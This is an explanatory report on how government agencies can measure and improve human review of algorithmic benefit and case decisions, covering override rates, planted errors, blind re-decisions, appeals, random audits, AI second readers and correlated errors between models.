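PPC Land reports that the Dutch regulator suggests starting by tracking how often reviewers reject or change an algorithm's results. The figure is easy to collect but means little without an estimate of how often the software is wrong.

Suppose software recommends an outcome in 1,000 cases and reviewers override 10 of them, or 1 per cent. If the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, it makes 50 errors. Even if every override corrects one, 40 errors get through, which is four in five. If only half the overrides are right, 45 get through and reviewers have also introduced 5 new errors. As a formula:

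smallest share of errors that get through = 1 − (override rate ÷ software's error rate)

The formula applies when the error rate is at least as high as the override rate. The same 1 per cent override rate looks very different if the software is better:

| Software's error rate | Errors in 1,000 cases | Overrides | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 10 | At least 40 errors get through |
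| 1% | 10 | 10 | Reviewers may have caught every error, or none |
| 0.5% | 5 | 10 | At least 5 overrides are mistakes |

A 1 per cent override rate is therefore not enough to establish whether staff are really reviewing cases. A higher rate would not be reassuring by itself either, as the American bail judges showed. If an agency told its staff to override 5 per cent of recommendations, they would do so whether or not that many were wrong.

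#### What an override costs the reviewer

An override rate also depends on how much effort it takes to disagree. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied a Dutch city's algorithm register, a public list of the software the city uses. They focused on Avola, which applies fixed legal rules to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. They interviewed four municipal staff, held workshops with staff, ombudsman researchers and campaigners, and mapped how a wrong decision could get through.

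According to the register, Avola only supports decisions and a caseworker has the final say. A legal adviser from a campaign group pointed out that this leaves out the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and they have to write a report justifying their decision only if they depart from Avola's recommendation. Quality-assurance staff then check that report.

The time needed to justify overrides could sharply limit how often caseworkers make them. Suppose a caseworker has 360 minutes a day for 60 cases. Reading a case and accepting the recommendation takes 5 minutes, or 300 minutes for all 60. If each justification takes another 30 minutes, she has time for at most two overrides, a rate of 3.3 per cent, however many errors she notices. If the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, she will see three errors on an average day and have time to correct two.

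The requirement is sensible because an official who rejects a correct recommendation can also harm someone, and having to explain herself may stop her from acting on a hunch. But it makes disagreeing take much longer than agreeing. Asking for a one-minute reason in every case would take the same 360 minutes and remove that difference, though some of the reasons would doubtless become boilerplate.

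The study can't show how often any of this happens in the city, because it had only eight participants, none of them a caseworker, and no data on overrides. The points about justification reports and time pressure come from a campaigner's account of what might influence caseworkers. The study is still a useful warning against treating a low override rate as proof that the software is accurate.

The city couldn't have supplied the missing error rate either. Its assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights did not track errors. When the city was asked how it measured errors, it said they happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it", a claim nobody can check without a number.

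### Plant some errors

An agency can test its reviewers by planting cases in which it knows the recommendation is wrong. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, their measured catch rate is 75 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 86 per cent.

EDPS describes a 2023 medical experiment with a similar design, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists became significantly less accurate, whatever their level of experience.

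The result depends on which errors the agency plants. Staff can easily catch a recommendation to refuse a 90-year-old a pension for being too young, but a missing document is much harder to spot because nothing on the screen looks odd. Staff may also recognise the test cases, especially if the names were invented carelessly.

Planting errors to test reviewers can itself improve their performance, because people tend to miss a smaller share of errors when errors are common. If the software is normally wrong in 1 per cent of cases and the agency plants enough errors to raise this to 10 per cent, reviewers may perform better during the test than they usually do. The agency should therefore plant errors rarely and over a long period. It must also keep planted errors from affecting real people, for example by using copies of closed cases.

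### Decide some cases again, blind

The most informative check is to give a random sample of finished cases to experienced officials who can't see the software's recommendation or the original result. Their answers provide an estimate of how often the software was wrong, how often the first reviewer corrected it, and how often that reviewer overrode a correct recommendation.

Reviewing a sample of 400 cases at 30 minutes each takes 200 hours, about a sixth of the time one officer has for casework in a year. If 20 of the 400 decisions are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 3.3 to 7.6 per cent. That is precise enough to tell a good system from a terrible one, but not to detect a small improvement from year to year.

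The second official isn't always right. Suppose the blind reviewers disagree with 6 per cent of the original decisions. If two careful officials working separately would disagree on 5 per cent of the same files, most of that 6 per cent could be ordinary differences of judgement. To find out, the agency should give some files to two blind reviewers and send their disagreements to a senior panel.

Blind reviewers will also repeat any mistake in the rules they follow, such as the faulty British guidance on averaging carers' earnings. Some of the panel should therefore come from outside the agency and work from the law itself. Even they can't see evidence that nobody collected, so they need to phone the claimant in some cases.

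### Count successful appeals

Appeals are often the only evidence that outsiders can see. A high success rate on appeal is worth investigating, but the rate can make an agency look far better or worse than it is, depending on which decisions are included. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the two sides argued over how often officials had wrongly refused or stopped disability benefits. The reversal rate was 58.6 per cent among decisions that went to a hearing and 3.3 per cent among all decisions.

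Neither figure is the error rate. The first covers only people who thought their case was worth fighting, and the second counts every decision that wasn't appealed as correct. An appeal may succeed because of a new doctor's letter, even though the original official read the file properly. People the software wrongly approves won't appeal, so neither figure counts those errors.

Changes in appeal figures over time can also mislead. If a local charity starts helping people with strong cases to appeal, the number of appeals and the success rate may both rise even though the agency's decisions are no worse. If the agency shortens the deadline for appealing, the number of appeals will fall, and managers may mistake this for better decisions.

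### Who can run these checks

Four of the five checks need information that the agency holds. Planted errors and blind re-decisions also need its active cooperation, so a claimant can't do either. De Troya and colleagues found that the Dutch register offered outsiders little help, because it recorded only a "yes" to show that the city had done each of its privacy and fundamental rights assessments, and didn't publish the findings. The campaigners thought that ordinary citizens would struggle with a freedom of information request, and the fundamental rights assessment contained no error rates anyway.

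Dutch municipal ombudsmen are in a stronger position because cities must cooperate with their investigations. National auditors often have similar powers, and much of what is known about HMRC's travel checks comes from a national auditor. An auditor could request 400 random files and have them decided again without first proving that anyone acted in bad faith. A claimant in court usually starts with one file, which may not be enough to show that the official never read it.

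## What can an agency do when it cannot review every case?

If an auditor showed that officials weren't reading most of their files, the agency would still have the same files and the same officials. Its options differ a lot in who pays for them and whom they protect:

| Option | Who bears most of the cost | Whom it protects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire reviewers | Taxpayers | Everyone with a case | Good evidence that time changes decisions |
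| Open fewer enquiries | Taxpayers, through missed overpayments | People flagged by mistake | HMRC's restart, without a comparison group |
| Let people answer before payment stops | Taxpayers, for a few extra weeks | Eligible people who reply | HMRC's restart |
| Simplify the rule | Depends on the new rule | People whose cases turned on a judgement | Mostly reasoning |
| Automate approvals only | Taxpayers, and claimants who must later repay | People with simple cases | Faster decisions; little on those left behind |
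| Review a random sample | The agency, modestly | Mostly future claimants | Sound statistics and long use |
| Rely on appeals | Claimants and courts | People who persist | Many wrong decisions go unchallenged |
| Charge fees, set limits or check identity | Applicants | Staff, and applicants who get through | Cuts demand quickly, but also access |
| Use AI as a second reader | The agency, modestly | People whose errors it spots | Promising tests, few public trials |

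### Match the cases to the staff

Hiring is the most direct answer, and DWP reported examining every Carer's Allowance alert after increasing its resources by about a quarter. But new recruits can take years to become good reviewers. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a California unemployment claims processor who still took questions to senior colleagues because he had "only been here 17 years".

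An agency that can't hire more staff can limit the enquiries it opens to the number its existing staff can finish, as HMRC did when it restarted its Child Benefit checks at 50 a week. This works when the agency starts the cases itself, as it does when it investigates existing claims, but it can't control how many people lose their jobs and apply for help.

Ranking the queue is a weaker substitute. *Designing AI for Prosecutorial Governance* (Sobrino, Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes software for the state prosecutor's office in Zacatecas, Mexico. Each week it lists 300 open cases that resemble ones the office previously finished within six months. On past data, about 74 per cent of the listed cases finished in that time. But the office registers 1,831 new cases a month, closes 746 and settles another 217, so the backlog grows by about 870. The list can't slow that growth unless it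 also helps staff work faster.

A case also counts as finished if prosecutors decide they can do nothing more or pass it to another unit. The list could therefore improve the office's statistics while victims with harder cases wait longer. Sobrino and colleagues partly address this with a second weekly list, of about 1,000 cases that are unlikely to finish soon, so managers can look for those that have stalled or passed a legal deadline. They plan to test the system in a randomised trial.

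Staff cuts make strict ranking much harsher. In the earlier example, an agency had 100 examinations for 60 high-ranked files, 80 medium and 200 low. It could reserve 60 for the high group, 25 for the medium and 15 for the low, which gives a medium file a 31 per cent chance and a low one 7.5 per cent. If the budget halved and the agency kept these proportions, every file's chance would halve. Under strict ranking, the high group would keep an 83 per cent chance and the others would have none. Moon and Guha show that under such ranking, the relative gap between groups can grow without limit as resources shrink.

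### Let people answer before the payment stops

HMRC now gives Child Benefit claimants a month to reply to its letter before it suspends payments. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC expects to suspend payments only for those who don't reply, typically for up to five weeks before ending the claim. Someone who overlooks the letter will therefore probably notice the missing payment in time to respond.

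If HMRC flags 1,000 families who each receive £170 a month, and 400 are ineligible, waiting a month before stopping payments means paying £68,000 to people who shouldn't get it. The other 600 families keep £102,000 that they would otherwise have lost for a time. HMRC can try to recover the £68,000 later, but it can't undo the missed rent payments that stopping an eligible family's money might cause.

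Suspending payments may prompt more people to reply, and HMRC has some data that could test this. At the end of October 2025, it opened about 370 enquiries without suspending payments first. HMRC could compare the reply rate in these cases with that of the 23,794 families whose payments it suspended immediately. The test would be rough, because in the 370 cases HMRC also checked payroll records first and sent a shorter letter.

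Delaying a suspension does not help new applicants, who have no payment to keep. An agency can instead give them a provisional payment while they wait, but this is riskier because the agency knows less about them.

### Simplify the rule

Some cases need a person only because the rule is vague. Colorado pays unemployment benefit to some people who quit after an unreasonable pay cut. To decide whether a cut was unreasonable, an official must consider whether the employer cut everyone's pay, how the business was doing and whether similar workers accepted the cut. The state could instead count any permanent cut of more than 15 per cent as unreasonable. Software could apply that rule using payroll records, but a worker whose employer singled her out for a 14 per cent cut would not qualify.

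A simpler rule can also be more generous. A British carer who earns £1 over the weekly limit loses the whole £83.30 benefit. If DWP ignored breaches of less than £10, many alerts would need no investigation, though a carer £11 over would still lose the full amount. Reducing the benefit by £1 for each £1 over the limit would be fairer, and fewer carers would build up ruinous debts. But DWP would then need to know each carer's exact earnings every week, and staff would have more small adjustments to make.

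Changing a rule often requires legislation, and rebuilding a service around it can take years. Schmitz and colleagues studied 84 cases of AI-related surges and found that governments had made redesigns in 13, all of them small. South Korea, for example, introduced a service for checking whether case numbers in its electronic civil courts were genuine. Larger reforms could include paying some benefits automatically from official records, so nobody has to apply.

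### Automate only the approvals

Canada's visitor visa software can find people eligible but can't refuse them, and the American system for bereaved military families works similarly. The case for this design is strong because straightforward applicants get quick answers, staff have more time for the others, and a software error can't directly cause a refusal.

The main objection to automatic approval is that it could make things harder for qualified applicants left in the queue. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 900 qualify. Software correctly approves 600, leaving officers to review 400, of whom 300 qualify. The share of applicants officers should reject has risen from one in ten to one in four. Officers may then look harder, which should help them catch bad applications. But if they are suspicious of applicants just because the software did not approve them, they will demand more proof from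 the 300 qualified applicants, whose evidence has not changed.

Some of those 300 will be there because they have never travelled or have an unusual job. Others may belong to groups that officers approved less often in the past, if the software learned from those decisions. Telling officers to ignore the sorting helps only if they actually ignore it. An agency should therefore track how many qualified people officers refuse, as well as how quickly the software approves the easy cases.

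Wrongful approvals are the other risk, and they can also harm the person approved. Afane and colleagues point out that approving a claim without enough evidence can create an overpayment that the agency later reclaims. British carers have had to repay overpayments. An agency could promise not to reclaim money that its software awarded by mistake to people who had told the truth. The agency would then bear the cost of these errors, which would give it a good reason to test the software.

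HMRC came close to approval-only automation in November 2025, when it automatically restored 5,327 Child Benefit payments after its simplified payroll check. That was a reasonable choice after it had wrongly suspended payments to thousands of families, but some of the restored payments may have gone to people who had moved abroad. Rechecking a few hundred of the restored cases would show roughly how many.

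### Review a random sample

If an agency rechecks 1,000 randomly chosen decisions and finds 50 errors, it can estimate that about 5 per cent of all its decisions are wrong. The usual margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ sample size)

Here the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 3.6 and 6.4 per cent. The precision depends almost entirely on the size of the sample. A sample of a thousand cases gives nearly the same precision for a department with 10 million decisions as for one with 100,000, so large agencies can review a much smaller share of their decisions. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

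The US Social Security Administration's inspector general used this method on "critical payments", which staff issue in situations such as dire need. SSA OIG's *Employees Did not Accurately Process 38 Percent of Critical Payments* (2026) estimates that staff mishandled about 27,000 of those issued in the 2023 fiscal year. The auditors examined only 175 of the 70,980 payments, according to *Critical Payment Errors* (2026), a blog post that quotes the audit. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. That is wide, but even the low end of the range, about 31 percent, would show a serious problem.

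Rechecking a sample corrects only the errors in that sample. If 5 per cent of 100,000 decisions are wrong, rechecking 1,000 lets the agency fix about 50 errors, and about 4,950 people still have a wrong decision. Those people benefit only if reviewers find a common cause and the agency searches for everyone affected by it. A sample can also miss rare faults. If a faulty rule affects one case in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of including none of the affected cases.

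The agency also has to sample both the cases its software flags and the cases it doesn't. Suppose software flags 5,000 of 100,000 claims, and 2,000 of the flagged claims are wrong. About 40 per cent of a sample of flagged claims will be wrong, whether the software missed 100 wrong claims or 10,000. If staff also sample 1,000 of the 95,000 unflagged claims and find 20 wrong, the software probably missed between 1,100 and 2,700 in total.

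An agency needs to sample refusals as well as payments. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) explains that American unemployment offices already recheck a random set of eligibility decisions every quarter. It also cites an estimate that 44 per cent of food-aid refusals are incorrect, and an audit of payments alone would miss these errors.

### Wait for people to appeal

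Relying on appeals limits the agency's extra work to disputed decisions, but many people with a wrong decision don't dispute it. They may trust the official letter, miss the deadline, fear a hearing or be too ill to prepare for one. They may also reasonably decide that a small sum isn't worth the effort.

Waiting also wears people down. Magesh and colleagues cite figures showing that, as of 2017, injured American veterans waited an average of five to seven years for a final answer on a disability appeal, and an estimated 7 per cent died before receiving one. By April 2026, HMRC had 507 Child Benefit cases open again because claimants had asked it to reconsider, compared with 9,010 confirmed as ineligible, though the figures don't show how many of the 9,010 had given up.

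An invented example shows how appeals move the cost. An agency refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. Checking every refusal for half an hour would take 5,000 hours, and reviewers might catch half of the errors. The agency skips this and waits for appeals:

- 15 per cent of the wrongly refused people appeal, as do 5 per cent of the others, which makes 600 appeals.
- Each takes the claimant 10 hours and the tribunal 6, a total of 9,600 hours.
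- If 70 per cent of the wrongly refused people who appeal win, the tribunal corrects 105 errors.

Society spends almost twice as many hours and corrects about a fifth as many errors. The agency still appears to have saved 5,000 hours, because most of the new work falls on people outside its budget. Appeals are a poor replacement for getting the decision right the first time, but they remain essential for people the other checks miss, and a tribunal can reject a rule that the agency's own reviewers must follow.

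### Make it harder to apply

An agency can also reduce the number of cases it receives. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had responded to more than half of the surges they studied, though often only by publishing guidance on using AI. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Japan blocked certain internet addresses from submitting comments on its energy plan. The Netherlands stopped middlemen from collecting fees on certain objections to property valuations.

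These measures are popular because they are quick to introduce. Raising a fee takes much less time than training reviewers or rebuilding a computer system. Schmitz and colleagues expect such barriers to stop most surges. But fees deter people who are poor, and online identity checks deter people who struggle with computers, whether or not their claims are good. Many places also prohibit charging people to apply for welfare. Limiting the number of submissions does not reduce their length, which had increased in more of the cases than their number had.

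Schmitz and colleagues consider identity checks the most defensible of these measures, if governments prepare them early. A reliable digital identity lets an agency limit each person to a reasonable number of requests and fill in details the government already holds, which makes applying easier. People without the right documents still need another way to apply. Schmitz and colleagues did not measure how well any of the responses worked, so their optimism rests mainly on earlier surges.

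### Let AI read every file

All of these options are based on the assumption that reading is expensive, but AI may soon make it cheaper. In Schmitz and colleagues' survey of more than 2,000 government services, the language models cost about $200 in total, or roughly 9 cents per service. At that price, reading a million benefit claims would cost about $90,000, whereas in the earlier example it would take 278 officers a full year. Long medical files would cost more to read, but probably still far less than an official's time.

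The most promising use of AI is as a second check for mistakes in decisions already made. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 decisions are wrong, and the AI flags 60 per cent of the errors and 3 per cent of the correct decisions. Staff would then receive 5,850 cases, of which 3,000 are wrong. At half an hour each, two or three officers could check them in a year. The same officers would find only about 290 errors in 5,850 cases picked at random. The AI would still miss 2,000 errors, which is a reason to keep the random sample.

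A U.S. federal advisory body has recommended that agencies with large caseloads consider using AI to find errors. The Social Security Administration already uses AI to flag possible mistakes in disability decisions.

#### How well do models judge cases?

Models can be good at applying rules to complete files but much worse at detecting that a file is incomplete. Afane and colleagues wrote 250 questions on Colorado unemployment law with help from the state's training materials. More than half left out a fact that an official would need. Four AI systems were right on 84 to 90 per cent of the complete cases. They should have asked for more information on the incomplete ones, but did so only 15 per cent of the time on average. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrongly denied benefits in 68 per cent of the incomplete cases.

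Telling the models to be careful raised GPT 5.2's recognition of incomplete cases from 30 to 90 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on complete ones from 85 to 68 per cent because it withheld decisions it should have made. A checklist worked better. The system listed the facts the law required, searched for each one, then checked its search before deciding, and it scored 89 per cent on both kinds of case. Newer models may need less help, and real files are messier than these cases because people contradict each other as well as leave things out.

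A second reader also has to check the amount, not just whether to pay, because Carer's Allowance and tax credit disputes are often about amounts. In *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test on insurance claims, six models were right about whether to pay 74 to 80 per cent of the time, but right about both the decision and the amount only 48 to 73 per cent of the time.

#### What the public trials found

Magesh and colleagues ran a randomised trial with Colorado's unemployment office. Eight officials worked on past claims, with an AI assistant in some weeks and without it in others. The assistant suggested questions to send to claimants and employers. All eight officials found it useful, but it saved an average of only 4 seconds per claim, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Quality reviewers who didn't know which drafts had involved AI saw no clear improvement in quality.

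The same reviewers tended to prefer the AI's unedited questions to those staff had originally sent in these cases, by 54 to 31 per cent, though this comparison was small. One explanation is that officials in the trial had no backlog and took more care than usual. If so, the AI might help more in a busy office, which the trial didn't test. The model was also small, because claimants' data had to stay on the state's own system, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The result still shows why an agency shouldn't judge a tool by asking staff whether they like it.

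Besides the asylum interview summaries described earlier, Britain's Home Office has tried a tool that searches for policy information. It saved 37 minutes per case, and the department saw no effect from either tool on the quality of decisions, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. Both tools help the official who makes the decision. The summary tool might be safer if the officer read the transcript first and the software then listed anything the draft decision had overlooked.

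### When two models make the same mistake

An agency might have one model decide each case and another check the decision, and involve a person only when the two models disagree. This works well if the models make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

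Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept something false:

shared misses = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of wrong decisions that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10 per cent of wrong decisions and their errors are uncorrelated, both will miss the same 10 out of every 1,000 wrong decisions. With a correlation of 0.36, both will miss the same 42.

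That was the average correlation between models from the same family in one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, which read the models' internal signals instead of their written answers. For models from different families it was 0.26, which would reduce the 42 to 33. Keeping the same family but halving each model's error rate would reduce the 42 to about 20. For an agency, choosing an accurate checker therefore matters more than buying from a different company.

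Adding more models doesn't help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8 per cent of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9 per cent of cases. Judging short sentences is very different from deciding a claim, and some of these models are now old, but an agency would still be unwise to treat agreement among models as proof.

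The risk grows when AI also prepares the evidence. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI to fill in memos that some toxic-exposure claims depend on, according to U.S. Medicine. A second model that read only the memo could not detect what the first had left out. The second model should start from the original records, without being given the first model's answer.

### Who answers for the decision?

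If an EU agency let software decide whenever two models agreed, those decisions would still count as solely automated under Article 22, so the agency would generally need a law that allowed them for serious matters. British law is looser but still lets people ask for human intervention. Using an AI reader only to flag officials' own decisions for them to reconsider causes fewer legal problems, because an official remains responsible for each decision.

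Someone also has to be able to check how an agency oversees its tools. In *Asylum*, a written answer in April 2026, the British minister Norris (2026) told Parliament that the Home Office logs every question staff put to its asylum tools and can audit them. But in June the information regulator ruled that the department could withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots (Information Commissioner's Office, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). According to Computing, the department had also refused to give the campaign group Foxglove its assessment of the summary tool's effects on equality.

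*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing by a digital rights campaigner and a university researcher, argues that the Home Office's AI tools could be unlawful. An asylum seeker who suspects that a summary left out part of her interview would need to see both the summary and the transcript to prove it. The Home Office's logs will help her only if her lawyer can see them.
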